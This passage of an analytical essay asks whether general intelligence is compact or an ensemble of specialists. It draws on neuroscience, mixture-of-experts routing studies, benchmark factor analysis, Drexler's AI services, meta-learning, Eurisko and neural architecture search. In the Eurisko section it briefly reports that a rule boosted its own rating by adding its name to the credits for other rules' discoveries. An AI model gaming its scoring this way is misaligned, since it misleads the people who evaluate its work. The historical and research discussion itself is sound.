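At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In another set of studies, white infants recognised faces from four racial groups at three months but only from their own group at nine months. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* argues that a fully general recogniser would not narrow like this. But one would also expect a general learner with limited capacity to narrow if it saw mostly one kind of face. It's harder to see why a program that evolved for human faces would work about as well on monkey faces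 at six months.

This evidence doesn't show that the cortex is a blank slate. The same areas appear in the same places in nearly every brain, and the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* suggests that crude surgery may be the cause, but some inborn tuning for sound would also explain it. Echolocation and sight both tell a person where things are, so the region used for both may be better suited to working out spatial layout than to arbitrary tasks.

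Adult brains clearly have specialised parts, but a good share of them seem to come from a learning process that isn't specialised for faces or echoes. The two sides disagree less here than their labels suggest. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* guesses that people have some general machinery for planning, abstraction and learning, and that they become good at chess or the piano by growing dedicated circuits. It also allows that evolution may have started with an ensemble and been unable to switch to a compact design, even if one was possible. In that case the human brain would be weak evidence about which designs work best.

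The universal-learner view also needs something to coordinate the parts. To read a word aloud, for example, a person has to pass information from visual areas to language areas and on to the muscles of the mouth. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* assigns this job to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and compares them to a computer's central processor. On this account, the basal ganglia learn too, finding out through experience which regions to connect for which task.

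### What the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in

Engineers deliberately build a division of labour into many large language models. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each word or piece of a word to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, selects 8 experts out of 256 and leaves the rest unused, which saves a lot of computation. Goldfeder and colleagues take such designs as a sign that even apparently general models work best when they specialise internally.

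The name suggests a panel with a doctor, a lawyer and a programmer on it. To find out how accurate that is, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, recorded which experts five models used on nine sets of questions about subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They then calculated a score for how far each subject had experts of its own:

isolation = 1 − average similarity to the other subjects

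The similarity compares how often the router picks each expert for two subjects. A subject scores 0 if it uses experts in the same proportions as every other subject, and 1 if it shares no experts with them.

| Subject | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Law | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| General knowledge | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

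The Qwen model has partly separate groups of experts for medicine and law, while DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 use many of the same experts for everything. All three are capable across a wide range of subjects, so a general model apparently doesn't need separate experts for medicine. Wang and colleagues describe specialisation as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. However, their routing scores don't show that it is necessary, and DeepSeek-R1 seems to perform well with fairly little of it.

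They also used the scores to find the most specialised experts for a subject and concentrated further training on them, which brought large improvements in that subject with about 15% of the original training resources. This suggests that the specialisation is real where it occurs. But they measured it by counting how often the router picks each expert, and they cite other research in which such counts were a poor guide to how much an expert contributes to the output. Earlier studies also linked the choice of expert to parts of speech, so some experts may specialise in something like verbs rather than in a subject.

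The experts are quite unlike the narrow systems in komponisto's proposal, because they are trained together with the router and none could answer a medical question alone. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, removing a few especially important experts makes an entire model collapse. By contrast, a person with prosopagnosia loses the ability to recognise faces but keeps nearly every other ability. If a few experts support every ability, the model is less modular than the brain in at least this respect.

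### One general factor, or several?

Psychologists can study this question by comparing people's scores on different mental tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single underlying ability, *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same method to language models, using their benchmark scores in place of people's test scores.

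He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although only 42% of the scores were available. He then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called the first component, that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If every model that was better at algebra was also better at law and programming to the same degree, the first component would capture 100% of the differences. With five unrelated benchmarks, it would capture only about 20%. In tests on people, it typically captures 40% to 60%.

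For the 19 models with scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, it was 90%. Part of this just reflects progress, since later models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure dropped to 77%, and he mentions an earlier study of 591 models that found 66%. He also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark:

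| Period | Models | Share captured by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies all trained ever larger networks on more text in the second period, and then their methods began to diverge. Some models reasoned at length before answering, some used tools and some received extra training on code. With all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third.

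The samples of models are very small, as Krakauer acknowledges. He compared his results with those from randomly shuffled scores, and the first component passed this test whenever he could apply it, but a second component never did. He couldn't apply it to the last period, because four models are too few for four benchmarks. When he added the models one by one instead of dividing them into periods, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout. The evidence for one general factor is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its decline.

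The decline may also be partly due to tests becoming too easy, since average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink until they are mostly noise, which is unlikely to correlate with noise on other benchmarks. Krakauer notes that this makes the benchmark useless for factor analysis.

After Krakauer subtracted the first component, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, and the average correlation was −0.24. He concludes that strength in one area comes at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces most of the negative correlation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero,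 so a model above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equal variation, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if there were no real trade-offs. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics was positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

Even a strong general factor wouldn't settle the dispute between the compact and ensemble hypotheses. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests will correlate even without a general ability if they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Similarly, one model could beat another on every benchmark because it had more training data and therefore better versions of many separate skills. Factor analysis compares models with each other, so it can't show how any one of them works inside.

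### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, holds that human intelligence is specialised. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argued for LeCun's view in 2026 and gave their own account of the replies.

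They argue that people judge generality by their own abilities and so don't notice what they lack. Walking and seeing feel easy because evolution refined them, and chess feels hard because survival never depended on it. For computers it is the other way around, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that play far better are not particularly difficult to write, and the paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards. Other animals have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation. (This is an awkward example, since some blind people do learn to echolocate, though presumably not as well as bats.)

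According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, a simplified model of a computer that can carry out any computation. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and say that even if it is true, real brains have little time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

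Neither standard helps much in deciding whether people are general. Any laptop is close to a Turing machine, yet it learns nothing until somebody gives it a program for learning. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* makes the same distinction between a machine that can run any program and one that writes its own. And people are bound to be able to solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, because nearly all of them have no pattern to find.

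If Anyone Builds It looks instead at how far people have moved beyond what evolution prepared them for. Peregrine falcons can't swim and whales can't fly, but people have built machines that fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale, even though their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. If Anyone Builds It accepts on the same page that people can't match the best chess programs and that their intelligence isn't universal, but it treats generality as a matter of degree. This is more convincing than the claim that people adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved for, because it is hard to count building moon rockets as one of those kinds.

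Goldfeder and colleagues also say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", so there isn't much disagreement about what people can do. The more important dispute is about what to build. They expect specialists to outperform generalists because any system has limited capacity, and one that devotes it all to a single task should beat one that divides it among many. Their main example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. They write that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". If a generalist ever matched the specialists, they think it would do so by creating specialised parts inside itself.

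That is plausible for protein folding, where one narrow skill is very valuable. It's less plausible for work that combines several skills, such as running a hospital. Their proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a single adaptable system rather than a collection of fixed specialists. It could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Such a system is very close to the toolmaker in the discussion of the ensemble hypothesis, and it would be general AI under the definition used here.

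### General intelligence as a collection of services

A collection of specialised systems could also be general even if no single system in it were. Drexler (2019) proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* and called it *comprehensive AI services*. He described advanced AI as a growing range of systems that each perform a task for people, such as translating a document or designing a part, rather than as one mind with its own goals. One of the services would be developing new services. The collection would then be generally intelligent, roughly as an economy can produce almost anything although no single firm can. Drexler also expected AI systems to automate more and more of AI research.

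Drexler published the report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI released its first paper on GPT-2, one of the early large language models. Critics later objected that foundation models had refuted its account. Many readers had taken him to mean that developers would train a separate model for each task, beginning with the cheapest. But training a capable model from scratch is very expensive, and it makes more sense to pay for one broad model and adapt it.

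One critic illustrated the difference with invented prices. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Automation would spread slowly from task to task if each had to be automated from scratch, whereas with a general model, very little would be automated until the model was ready, and then a great deal would be automated quickly. Only a few companies could afford to build a general model, so most services in the economy would be built on the same few models and might share their faults.

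When Drexler returned to his report in 2023, he accepted part of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology, the language model, could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complicated than a collection of services, although he didn't think the point was decisive. He also thought general systems able to act on their own might be easier to build than he had supposed. But he still believed his overall picture fitted reality well, because people were adapting general models to particular jobs and connecting them to other software.

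Specialised systems remain attractive even when a general model can do the same work, because they can be smaller and therefore cheaper to run. A company that needs millions of translations a day has little reason to pay for a model that can also discuss philosophy, so it may take a general model, train it further on translation and compress the result. In this case the narrow model is made from the general one, which is the reverse of building a general intelligence from specialised parts.

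### Does a collection need a general coordinator?

Many language models now use narrow tools. As Krakauer describes, they run code, search the web and call other language models. To compare two mortgages, such a model might use a search engine to find current interest rates and a short program to calculate the repayments. The program is better at arithmetic than the model, but the model has to work out what to look up, what to calculate and how to explain the result.

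Krakauer therefore thinks that tests should cover the model together with its tools. Testing it alone, he says, is like measuring the intelligence of a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. That seems fair if the aim is to find out what the combination can achieve, but the parts don't necessarily contribute equally. The model can still attempt the question from memory if the search engine is unavailable, whereas without the model, a person would have to use the search engine and the calculator and coordinate them.

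A much simpler coordinator might be enough for some purposes. In Drexler's scheme, software could represent every task and every service as a point in the same space and pass each request to the nearest service. This would work well for requests that resemble what the services already do. But it has the same weakness as Chollet's lookup table, whose measure of nearness never improved. It also assumes that a single service can handle each request.

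Many requests can't be split into parts that specialists handle separately. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gave the example of an expedition like Columbus's, whose organiser has to divide his time between flattering royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. One specialist could say how likely the king is to pay, and another how likely the hull is to leak, but neither could say whether an extra week at court is worth more than an extra week in the shipyard. To decide that, the organiser has to know a little about everything, although he can be worse than each specialist at their own job.

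The comparison with an economy is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Firms and governments manage things that no individual could, but the people in them are general. An accountant notices when a question is one for the lawyers, and can learn a new tax system when the old one changes. Nobody has run an economy in which each worker could do only one thing and recognise nothing else.

For a fixed list of tasks, a large enough collection of narrow systems could replace a general one. But general AI must, by definition, also handle tasks that nobody prepared for. To do that, something in the collection must detect that no existing system fits the task and arrange for a new one. In Drexler's proposal, this is done by a service that develops other services, and most of the collection's ability to handle new tasks would depend on it. That service is arguably narrow too, since it would have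 only one job.

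## Is general intelligence narrow AI aimed at learning algorithms?

Drexler's service for developing services would be a strange kind of narrow AI, because its products could cover almost any task. The idea doesn't depend on the rest of his scheme and works as an argument of its own:

1. Designing learning algorithms is a task, just as playing chess is.
2. If a task is clear enough, engineers can build a narrow system that excels at it.
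3. A system that excelled at designing learning algorithms could produce a learner for any other task.
4. Therefore a narrow system, together with the learners it produced, could do whatever a general AI can do.

If this is right, general intelligence may just be narrow skill at finding learning algorithms. This task is special because success at it adds new skills, whereas Deep Blue's success at chess led only to more good chess moves. The system could also design a new learner for each task, like the toolmaker in the debate over the ensemble hypothesis, instead of finding one that suits every task.

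### Machines that design machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known early version in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The numbered argument goes in the opposite direction, from a system's ability to design learners to its ability to do everything.

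The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber came closer to the numbered argument in his 1987 diploma thesis. He proposed improving programs by random variation and selection, then using the same method to improve the programs that do the varying, and so on. His later Gödel machine can replace any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the new version will earn more reward. The proof must show that switching now is better than searching for longer, so in theory the machine can't accept a small gain that shuts out a larger one. In practice, people can rarely prove such things about the learning programs they use.

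A machine that relies on proof also needs grounds for trusting its successors. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this trust as a proof that whatever the successor concludes will be true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent set of axioms can't prove in general that everything it proves is true, so the machine can't fully trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a draft paper that offered ways around this problem in simple cases but left it unsolved for machines that reason with probabilities. Most real programs avoid the problem by testing new versions on sample tasks, which gives no guarantee about other tasks.

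### A disagreement from 2013

Jonah, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, doubted that AI research had made much progress towards general intelligence. In his view, the impressive programs of the time relied on brute-force computation and on "task specific algorithms generated by humans". Another commenter couldn't see how such algorithms differed from general intelligence, since people choose a problem and then design algorithms that solve it better, and didn't expect that to change fundamentally.

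Jonah answered with an analogy. A general AI should be able to prove the classification of finite simple groups, the Atiyah–Singer index theorem and thousands of other results from different areas of mathematics. AI research looked to him like an attempt to prove them one at a time. Work on one theorem may help with another, but writing an algorithm that can prove all of them is a very different project.

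He also thought that a good algorithm for one hard computational problem couldn't be used on another. The other participant disagreed and pointed to *constraint satisfaction*, where the aim is to break as few rules as possible. In an exam timetable, for example, the rules are that any two exams with students in common must be at different times. Many problems that look unrelated have this form, and a single algorithm gives the best known guarantee for all of them, as long as each rule involves only a few unknowns. The participant wrote that one could call constraint satisfaction another narrow task, but that by the same reasoning human intelligence and anything beyond it would be narrow too.

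A third participant, Jacob, added that his office-mate had never taken a linguistics class but was building a program to interpret sentences. He meant that the methods were fairly general, though each use required some tuning.

The constraint example shows that "one task" can cover many problems, but it doesn't fully answer Jonah. Mathematicians had to notice that these problems belong to one family, and the algorithm can't do that for the next family. In 2013, people and their programs could produce algorithms for many fields because the people could. The numbered argument requires a program that does the people's part. Language models can now write programs for problems in many fields, so Jonah's description of the state of the art is out of date. But they learned to do so from broad training rather than from practice at designing learning algorithms alone.

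### Two proposals from 2019

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, began by complaining that most papers in the field introduce or refine a single component, such as a type of memory or a way of choosing a network's initial settings. Clune listed more than fifty such components and asked who would ever put them together. A component that works well with some of the others may fail with the rest, and a machine with hundreds of interacting parts would be extremely hard to debug.

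His alternative is an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn the components instead. The history of computer vision encouraged him. Researchers first tried to write vision programs by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and let an algorithm learn how to use them. From about 2012, they let networks learn everything from the images. Clune expected the design of learning systems to change in the same way. Algorithms would take over three jobs, which he called pillars: designing the network, designing its learning procedure, and creating the tasks it learns from. He thought this path was slightly more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain.

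Language models have since become fairly general without closely following either path. People designed the networks and training procedure largely by hand, but nobody assembled the models' skills from dozens of separate components.

In the same year, Drexler argued that the feedback Good expected could begin without any system that modifies itself. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips, and he wrote that none of them "requires universal competence". Narrow systems could take over these tasks one after another, and each improvement would speed up the rest of the research.

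Drexler thought that developing a capability means building something that has it, and that the builder need not change. A development system can produce a translation service that then stays fixed and cannot develop anything itself. He thought that people overlook this because human learning and skill occur in the same head. He also thought that waiting for a self-modifying agent had made people complacent about the automation of research, which was already under way. Recent use of the term "recursive self-improvement" is closer to his picture than to Good's. When Simon Willison (2026) joked that it was OpenAI's "new AGI", he was commenting on an account of the company's researchers using coding agents in their work.

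However, Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that can act will also be better at learning, because the algorithms that teach them to choose actions can also choose which data to learn from. If so, there is a case for keeping learning and action together, since a fixed service that never acts might lose out to one that directs its own training. This would weaken Drexler's claim that agents add nothing to the research process, but it wouldn't affect the numbered argument, which allows either design.

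### The argument as a formula

Let p be a task distribution, and let D_T be the training data for a task T. A learning algorithm A turns the data into a trained model, A(D_T), and S_T is the model's score on that task. The best algorithm is then

A* = arg max_A E_{T∼p} [ S_T( A(D_T) ) ]

In words, the goal is to find the algorithm whose models have the highest average score over tasks drawn from p. This involves two levels of optimisation. On the inner level, an algorithm searches for a good model for one task. The outer level, which is meta-learning, is a search over algorithms that compares them by their models' average scores.

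Researchers have filled in the formula in different ways, two of which *AI-GAs* describes. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, people fix the inner procedure, usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. The outer search looks only for the best starting weights. With a single inner step of size α, a network that starts from weights θ reaches

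θ_T = θ − α∇L_T(θ)

on task T, where L_T measures its error. The outer search then adjusts θ to make the average of L_T(θ_T) as small as possible. The aim is a starting point that is one step away from being good at many things, even if it isn't good at any of them yet.

The other approach uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next. The outer search adjusts the network's weights between tasks, but they stay fixed during a task, so the network has to store anything it learns about the task in its internal state. Such a network can in principle carry out any learning procedure, including one nobody has thought of.

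Both methods depend on p, as an example with invented scores shows. One algorithm learns translation very well but board games poorly, while the other learns both decently.

| Algorithm | Translation | Board games | Average if 90% of tasks are translation | Average if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 80 | 20 | 74 | 50 |
| Balanced | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The outer search picks the specialised algorithm in the first case and the balanced one in the second. Neither average includes chemistry, so if two algorithms have equal scores on translation and board games, the search ranks them equally, even if only one of them could learn chemistry.

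Adding every possible task to the distribution doesn't help. If all tasks have equal weight, the No Free Lunch theorems imply that every algorithm has the same average performance, so the search can't find a better one. If the tasks are environments weighted by simplicity, the average is the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, and the algorithm that maximizes it is AIXI, which no computer can run. A useful distribution p has to lie between these two.

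The chosen algorithm may also work on tasks outside p if they share enough structure with the tasks inside it, but the search doesn't select for this. Peng (2021) wrote in *A Brief Survey of Associations Between Meta-Learning and General AI* that meta-learning at the time could usually improve models only for similar tasks, not vastly different ones. Peng hoped that more general methods would follow.

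### How narrow is algorithm design?

The first premise is easy to accept if a "task" is just something with an input and an output, since designing a learning algorithm takes in a description of a problem and produces a few pages of code. But a task that is narrow in this sense can require broad knowledge. Drexler's own example is translation, which has a simple format, but a system could do it better if it knew psychology, history and geophysics. Similarly, someone designing a learning algorithm for medical records would benefit from knowing that doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, so a missing test result is itself informative.

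The history of automatic programming suggests that such knowledge is important. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) recounts that automatic programming was a strong subfield for the first 25 years of AI and then nearly disappeared. He reports the researcher Lou Steinberg's explanation that a description much simpler than the finished program leaves a lot unsaid, and a system needs arbitrary knowledge of the real world to fill in the gaps. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Instead, programming became one of the main uses of language models, which learn from a very wide range of text. That fits Steinberg's explanation quite well, though the models also had a lot of code to learn from.

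Some of the work doesn't require this knowledge of the world. Once people have decided which designs to consider and how to score them, a program can search through them. Drexler conceded in 2019 that people would have to define the search spaces for some time, and that new architectures and new kinds of task would also depend on human insight. He thought automation could still speed up research a lot, because much of the work consists of trying out combinations of existing ideas. So parts of algorithm design can still be called narrow, but whether the whole job is narrow depends on whether programs can take over the parts he left to people.

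A system that has broad knowledge but only designs learning algorithms would still count as narrow AI, since its makers built it for one task. The numbered argument would still hold, but it would be less surprising, because the makers would first have to give the system much of the knowledge that people associate with general intelligence.

The third premise also needs a qualification, because a system that can learn a task may not yet be able to do it. Drexler argued that even an idealised, fully general learning algorithm would make it possible to learn any particular skill but would not ensure that the skill is learned, because time, information and computing power are limited. For example, a perfect learner for predicting the side effects of a new drug would still need data on patients who had taken it.

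### Who decides what counts as better?

Premise two requires a clear task, and "design a better learning algorithm" is clear only once somebody has chosen p. Meta-learning therefore shifts researchers' work from designing algorithms to designing tasks. Clune wanted to automate task design too, and considered it the least understood of his three jobs and probably the hardest.

One way to generate tasks is *self-play*, in which a system practises against copies of itself. The opponents get better as the system does, so it always has a suitable challenge. Self-play worked very well for Go and for the video game Dota. But the rules of the game stay the same, so stronger opponents make the tasks harder without adding new kinds. Clune argued that no amount of self-play would produce a system that could drive, write poetry or do science.

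Another possibility is to define intelligence, then search for whatever tasks make learners more intelligent. Clune rejected this partly because scientists and philosophers have for centuries failed to agree on a definition. Even a perfect definition might be useless for guiding a search. He borrowed an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria score zero, so the test can't show which to keep.

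The score can also mislead. Suppose a program searches for a route through a maze and scores higher the closer it gets to the exit. It may get stuck in a dead end right beside the exit, where every step towards the real route lowers its score. The steps that lead to intelligence might look equally unpromising at first.

A generator could produce tasks that are new and that at least one current learner can solve, without anyone having to define intelligence. Jonathan Brant and Stanley did this with mazes. This approach gives a search something to work with from the beginning, but an endless supply of mazes may never lead to chemistry. Peng doubted that unlimited task generation would produce the most useful tasks and suggested having another learner guide it. Someone would still have to choose a score for that learner.

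So each time, the choice moves up a level but still has to be made. Developers of language models have partly avoided this problem in practice by taking tasks from what people have already written. No one had to list the skills involved, but the breadth came from the people who wrote the text, not from a narrow program that chose its own tasks.

### Eurisko and the bootstrap fallacy

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that sixty people could write an intelligent program directly in about fifty years. He suggested programming a child's mind and teaching it instead, hoping that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". For decades afterwards, researchers tried to build programs that would learn and keep getting better at learning. According to Hall, the programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area their makers had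 defined, and the general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

Douglas Lenat came closest with AM, a 1976 program that started with about a hundred basic mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. It found the natural numbers and the primes, but then its discoveries became less and less interesting. Lenat concluded that new concepts needed new rules of thumb, so in his next program, Eurisko, rules could modify other rules and even themselves.

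Eurisko had some successes. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a space-battle game and won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, although he gave himself about 60% of the credit. Eurisko also showed what can go wrong when a program affects its own scoring. One of its rules got a high rating by adding its name to the list of contributors to other rules' valuable discoveries. Eventually Eurisko stopped making progress too.

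Lenat and John Seely Brown later worked out part of the reason. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language whose structure is close to that of mathematics. A small change to one of these programs often produced another meaningful concept. Rules of thumb were longer and less suited to Lisp, so a small change usually produced nonsense. AM had benefited from a match between language and subject that Lenat had provided without noticing, and the program couldn't create such a match itself.

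Failures like these gave rise to the phrase *bootstrap fallacy*, for the supposed mistake of believing a machine could improve itself without limit. Hall sets out the arguments behind it. One is that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and people don't experience runaway growth in intelligence either. Another is that a fast learner needs a strong inductive bias, which restricts what it can learn, while a learner with a weak bias is too slow for sizable problems, so any usable learner must be limited.

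Whether a loop of improvements stalls depends on how long each round takes and how much it improves the program. The research group Forethought considers how long rounds take. If every round takes the same time, progress is steady. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a single year. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, don't shrink fast enough to fit into any finite time, because their total has no limit. If the first round makes a program 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, all the rounds together make it only about 21% better, however quickly they come.

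However, the numbered argument doesn't require improvement without limit. A program could design excellent learners for everything people do and then never get better at designing them. Hall similarly distinguishes creating an AI as intelligent as a person from being able to improve forever. The bootstrap fallacy is therefore a stronger objection to Good's explosion than to the claim that a narrow designer could produce general AI. In Eurisko's history, the stronger evidence against that claim is how much the program's success depended on Lenat's choices.

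### Evolution as an unintelligent designer

Evolution produced human minds without any knowledge of learning algorithms or anything else. Clune calls it an existence proof that a simple procedure can generate general intelligence, and the only approach people can be certain works. Evolution also shows that designing algorithms doesn't strictly require broad knowledge, because blind variation and selection can replace it given enough time, but Clune describes the computation evolution needed as unfathomable.

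Hall also uses evolution to argue against the bootstrap fallacy. Like AM, evolution searches for structures and builds on what it finds, so the number of possible next steps keeps growing. If the fallacy were right, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that something keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and he expects that programmers could copy it. He quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who wondered how genes can describe such a variety of animals so that small genetic changes produce interesting differences. Lisp gave AM this same property for mathematics and Eurisko's rules lacked it, but nobody had to supply it for evolution.

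Engineers may not work in the same way. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* predicts that searches of this kind will help with adjustable settings, while people design most of the learning algorithm inside and understand how it works. In the discussion of the post, its author argued that an outer search is too slow to contribute much information to the design. For example, picking the best of 1,000 candidates supplies at most about ten bits, and each candidate may need a full training run before it can be scored. Evolution made up for this slowness with billions of years and vast numbers of organisms.

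Evolution is also an awkward example of narrow skill at designing learners. It selected organisms for leaving descendants, and better learning only sometimes helped with that. The tasks included everything that living things had to deal with, including one another, which is far broader than any set of tasks a researcher has written down.

Hall was more convinced by the reply that a scientific community can overcome the biases that may leave a single scientist stuck. The community can try many biases until one fits the part of the world it is studying, and he saw no upper limit to what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build a community of such machines, so he concluded that unlimited improvement is possible after all. But he thought it would take many AIs at the level of research scientists, which is a long way from a single program that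 does one narrow job.

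## What have systems that search for better algorithms achieved?

Eurisko stalled in the 1980s, but since 2016 researchers have built many more programs that search for better algorithms, with far more computing power and with scoring rules that the programs can't rewrite. Most of them follow the same loop:

1. Propose a variant of an existing candidate, such as a network with an extra layer.
2. Train the variant, or simply run it if it needs no training.
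3. Score the result.
4. Keep the best candidates and go back to step 1.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system as a generator that proposes changes and an evaluator that scores them. This loop of proposing and scoring is the outer level of the two-level formula for meta-learning. People decide in advance what the generator may propose (the *search space*) and what the evaluator rewards.

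Scores from the search itself tend to be too high. If a program tries a thousand equally good candidates on a small set of tasks, some will do well by luck, and the program will pick one of those. So each discovery's results on tasks not used in the search matter a lot.

### Networks that design networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. The first task was to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters that scan the picture. Each choice had four options, giving 64 combinations per layer and about 10^27 for a 15-layer network. The controller could also add connections that skip layers.

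Each proposed network trained on 45,000 photographs and then classified 5,000 others. The controller's reward was the cube of the network's accuracy on those 5,000. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86. The controller then became more likely to propose networks similar to those that had earned high rewards.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took two weeks, which would be about 31 years on a single chip. After some further tuning, the best network misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, against 3.74% for the previous best network of a similar design. However, Zoph and Le's comparison also includes a newer network, designed by people, that misclassified 3.46%.

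Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the repeated unit of a network that reads text word by word. The usual score is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model has for the next word, so lower is better. The new cell reached 62.4 on a standard collection of text, 3.6 lower than the previous best. It also set a record when they used it to predict single characters instead of words in the same text. The cell therefore transferred to a new task, though a closely related one.

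It wasn't clear how much of this success came from the controller. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) replaced clever search with random choice. In one version, they started training over 300 randomly chosen designs and repeatedly dropped the weaker ones, so only the promising designs were fully trained. In the other, all the designs shared one set of weights, so scoring each one took very little computation. The table compares both versions with two leading search methods, ENAS and DARTS, on the same text collection.

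| Method | Perplexity | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Best network designed by people | 54.4 | none |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | not known |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 |
| ENAS, retrained with other code | 58.6 | not known |
| Earlier random-search baseline | 59.4 | 2 |

On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. Earlier comparisons had made random search look much worse because they tested very few random designs. On a text dataset, one tested a single design and another tested eight.

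The random searches were noisy too. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-weights search with different random numbers, it reached 56.5 instead of 55.5, a bigger difference than the one between most of the methods in the table. They also looked at 12 recent conference papers that introduced search methods and found that none of them came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. (The winning hand-designed network used an improved output layer that the others lacked, so it isn't a pure comparison of designs.)

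Some arithmetic makes the success of random search less surprising. In the search space for text, a cell has eight nodes, and each takes its input from one earlier point and applies one of four functions. That gives about 2.6 billion possible cells. But 300 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one cell from the best 1%, whatever the size of the space. If the best 1% are all nearly as good as the very best, random search will do nearly as well as any method can. The people who designed the space had made that likely by including only functions and connections they already knew to be useful, so they deserve much of the credit for these networks.

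### Starting from basic arithmetic

One response was to remove as much human knowledge as possible from the search space. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real and colleagues at Google represented learning algorithms as short programs made of basic mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors. The search began with empty programs and changed them at random, for example by inserting or altering an instruction. It scored each program by how well it learned to tell two classes of small pictures apart. According to *MadEvolve* (2026), the search rediscovered gradient descent and other basics of machine learning.

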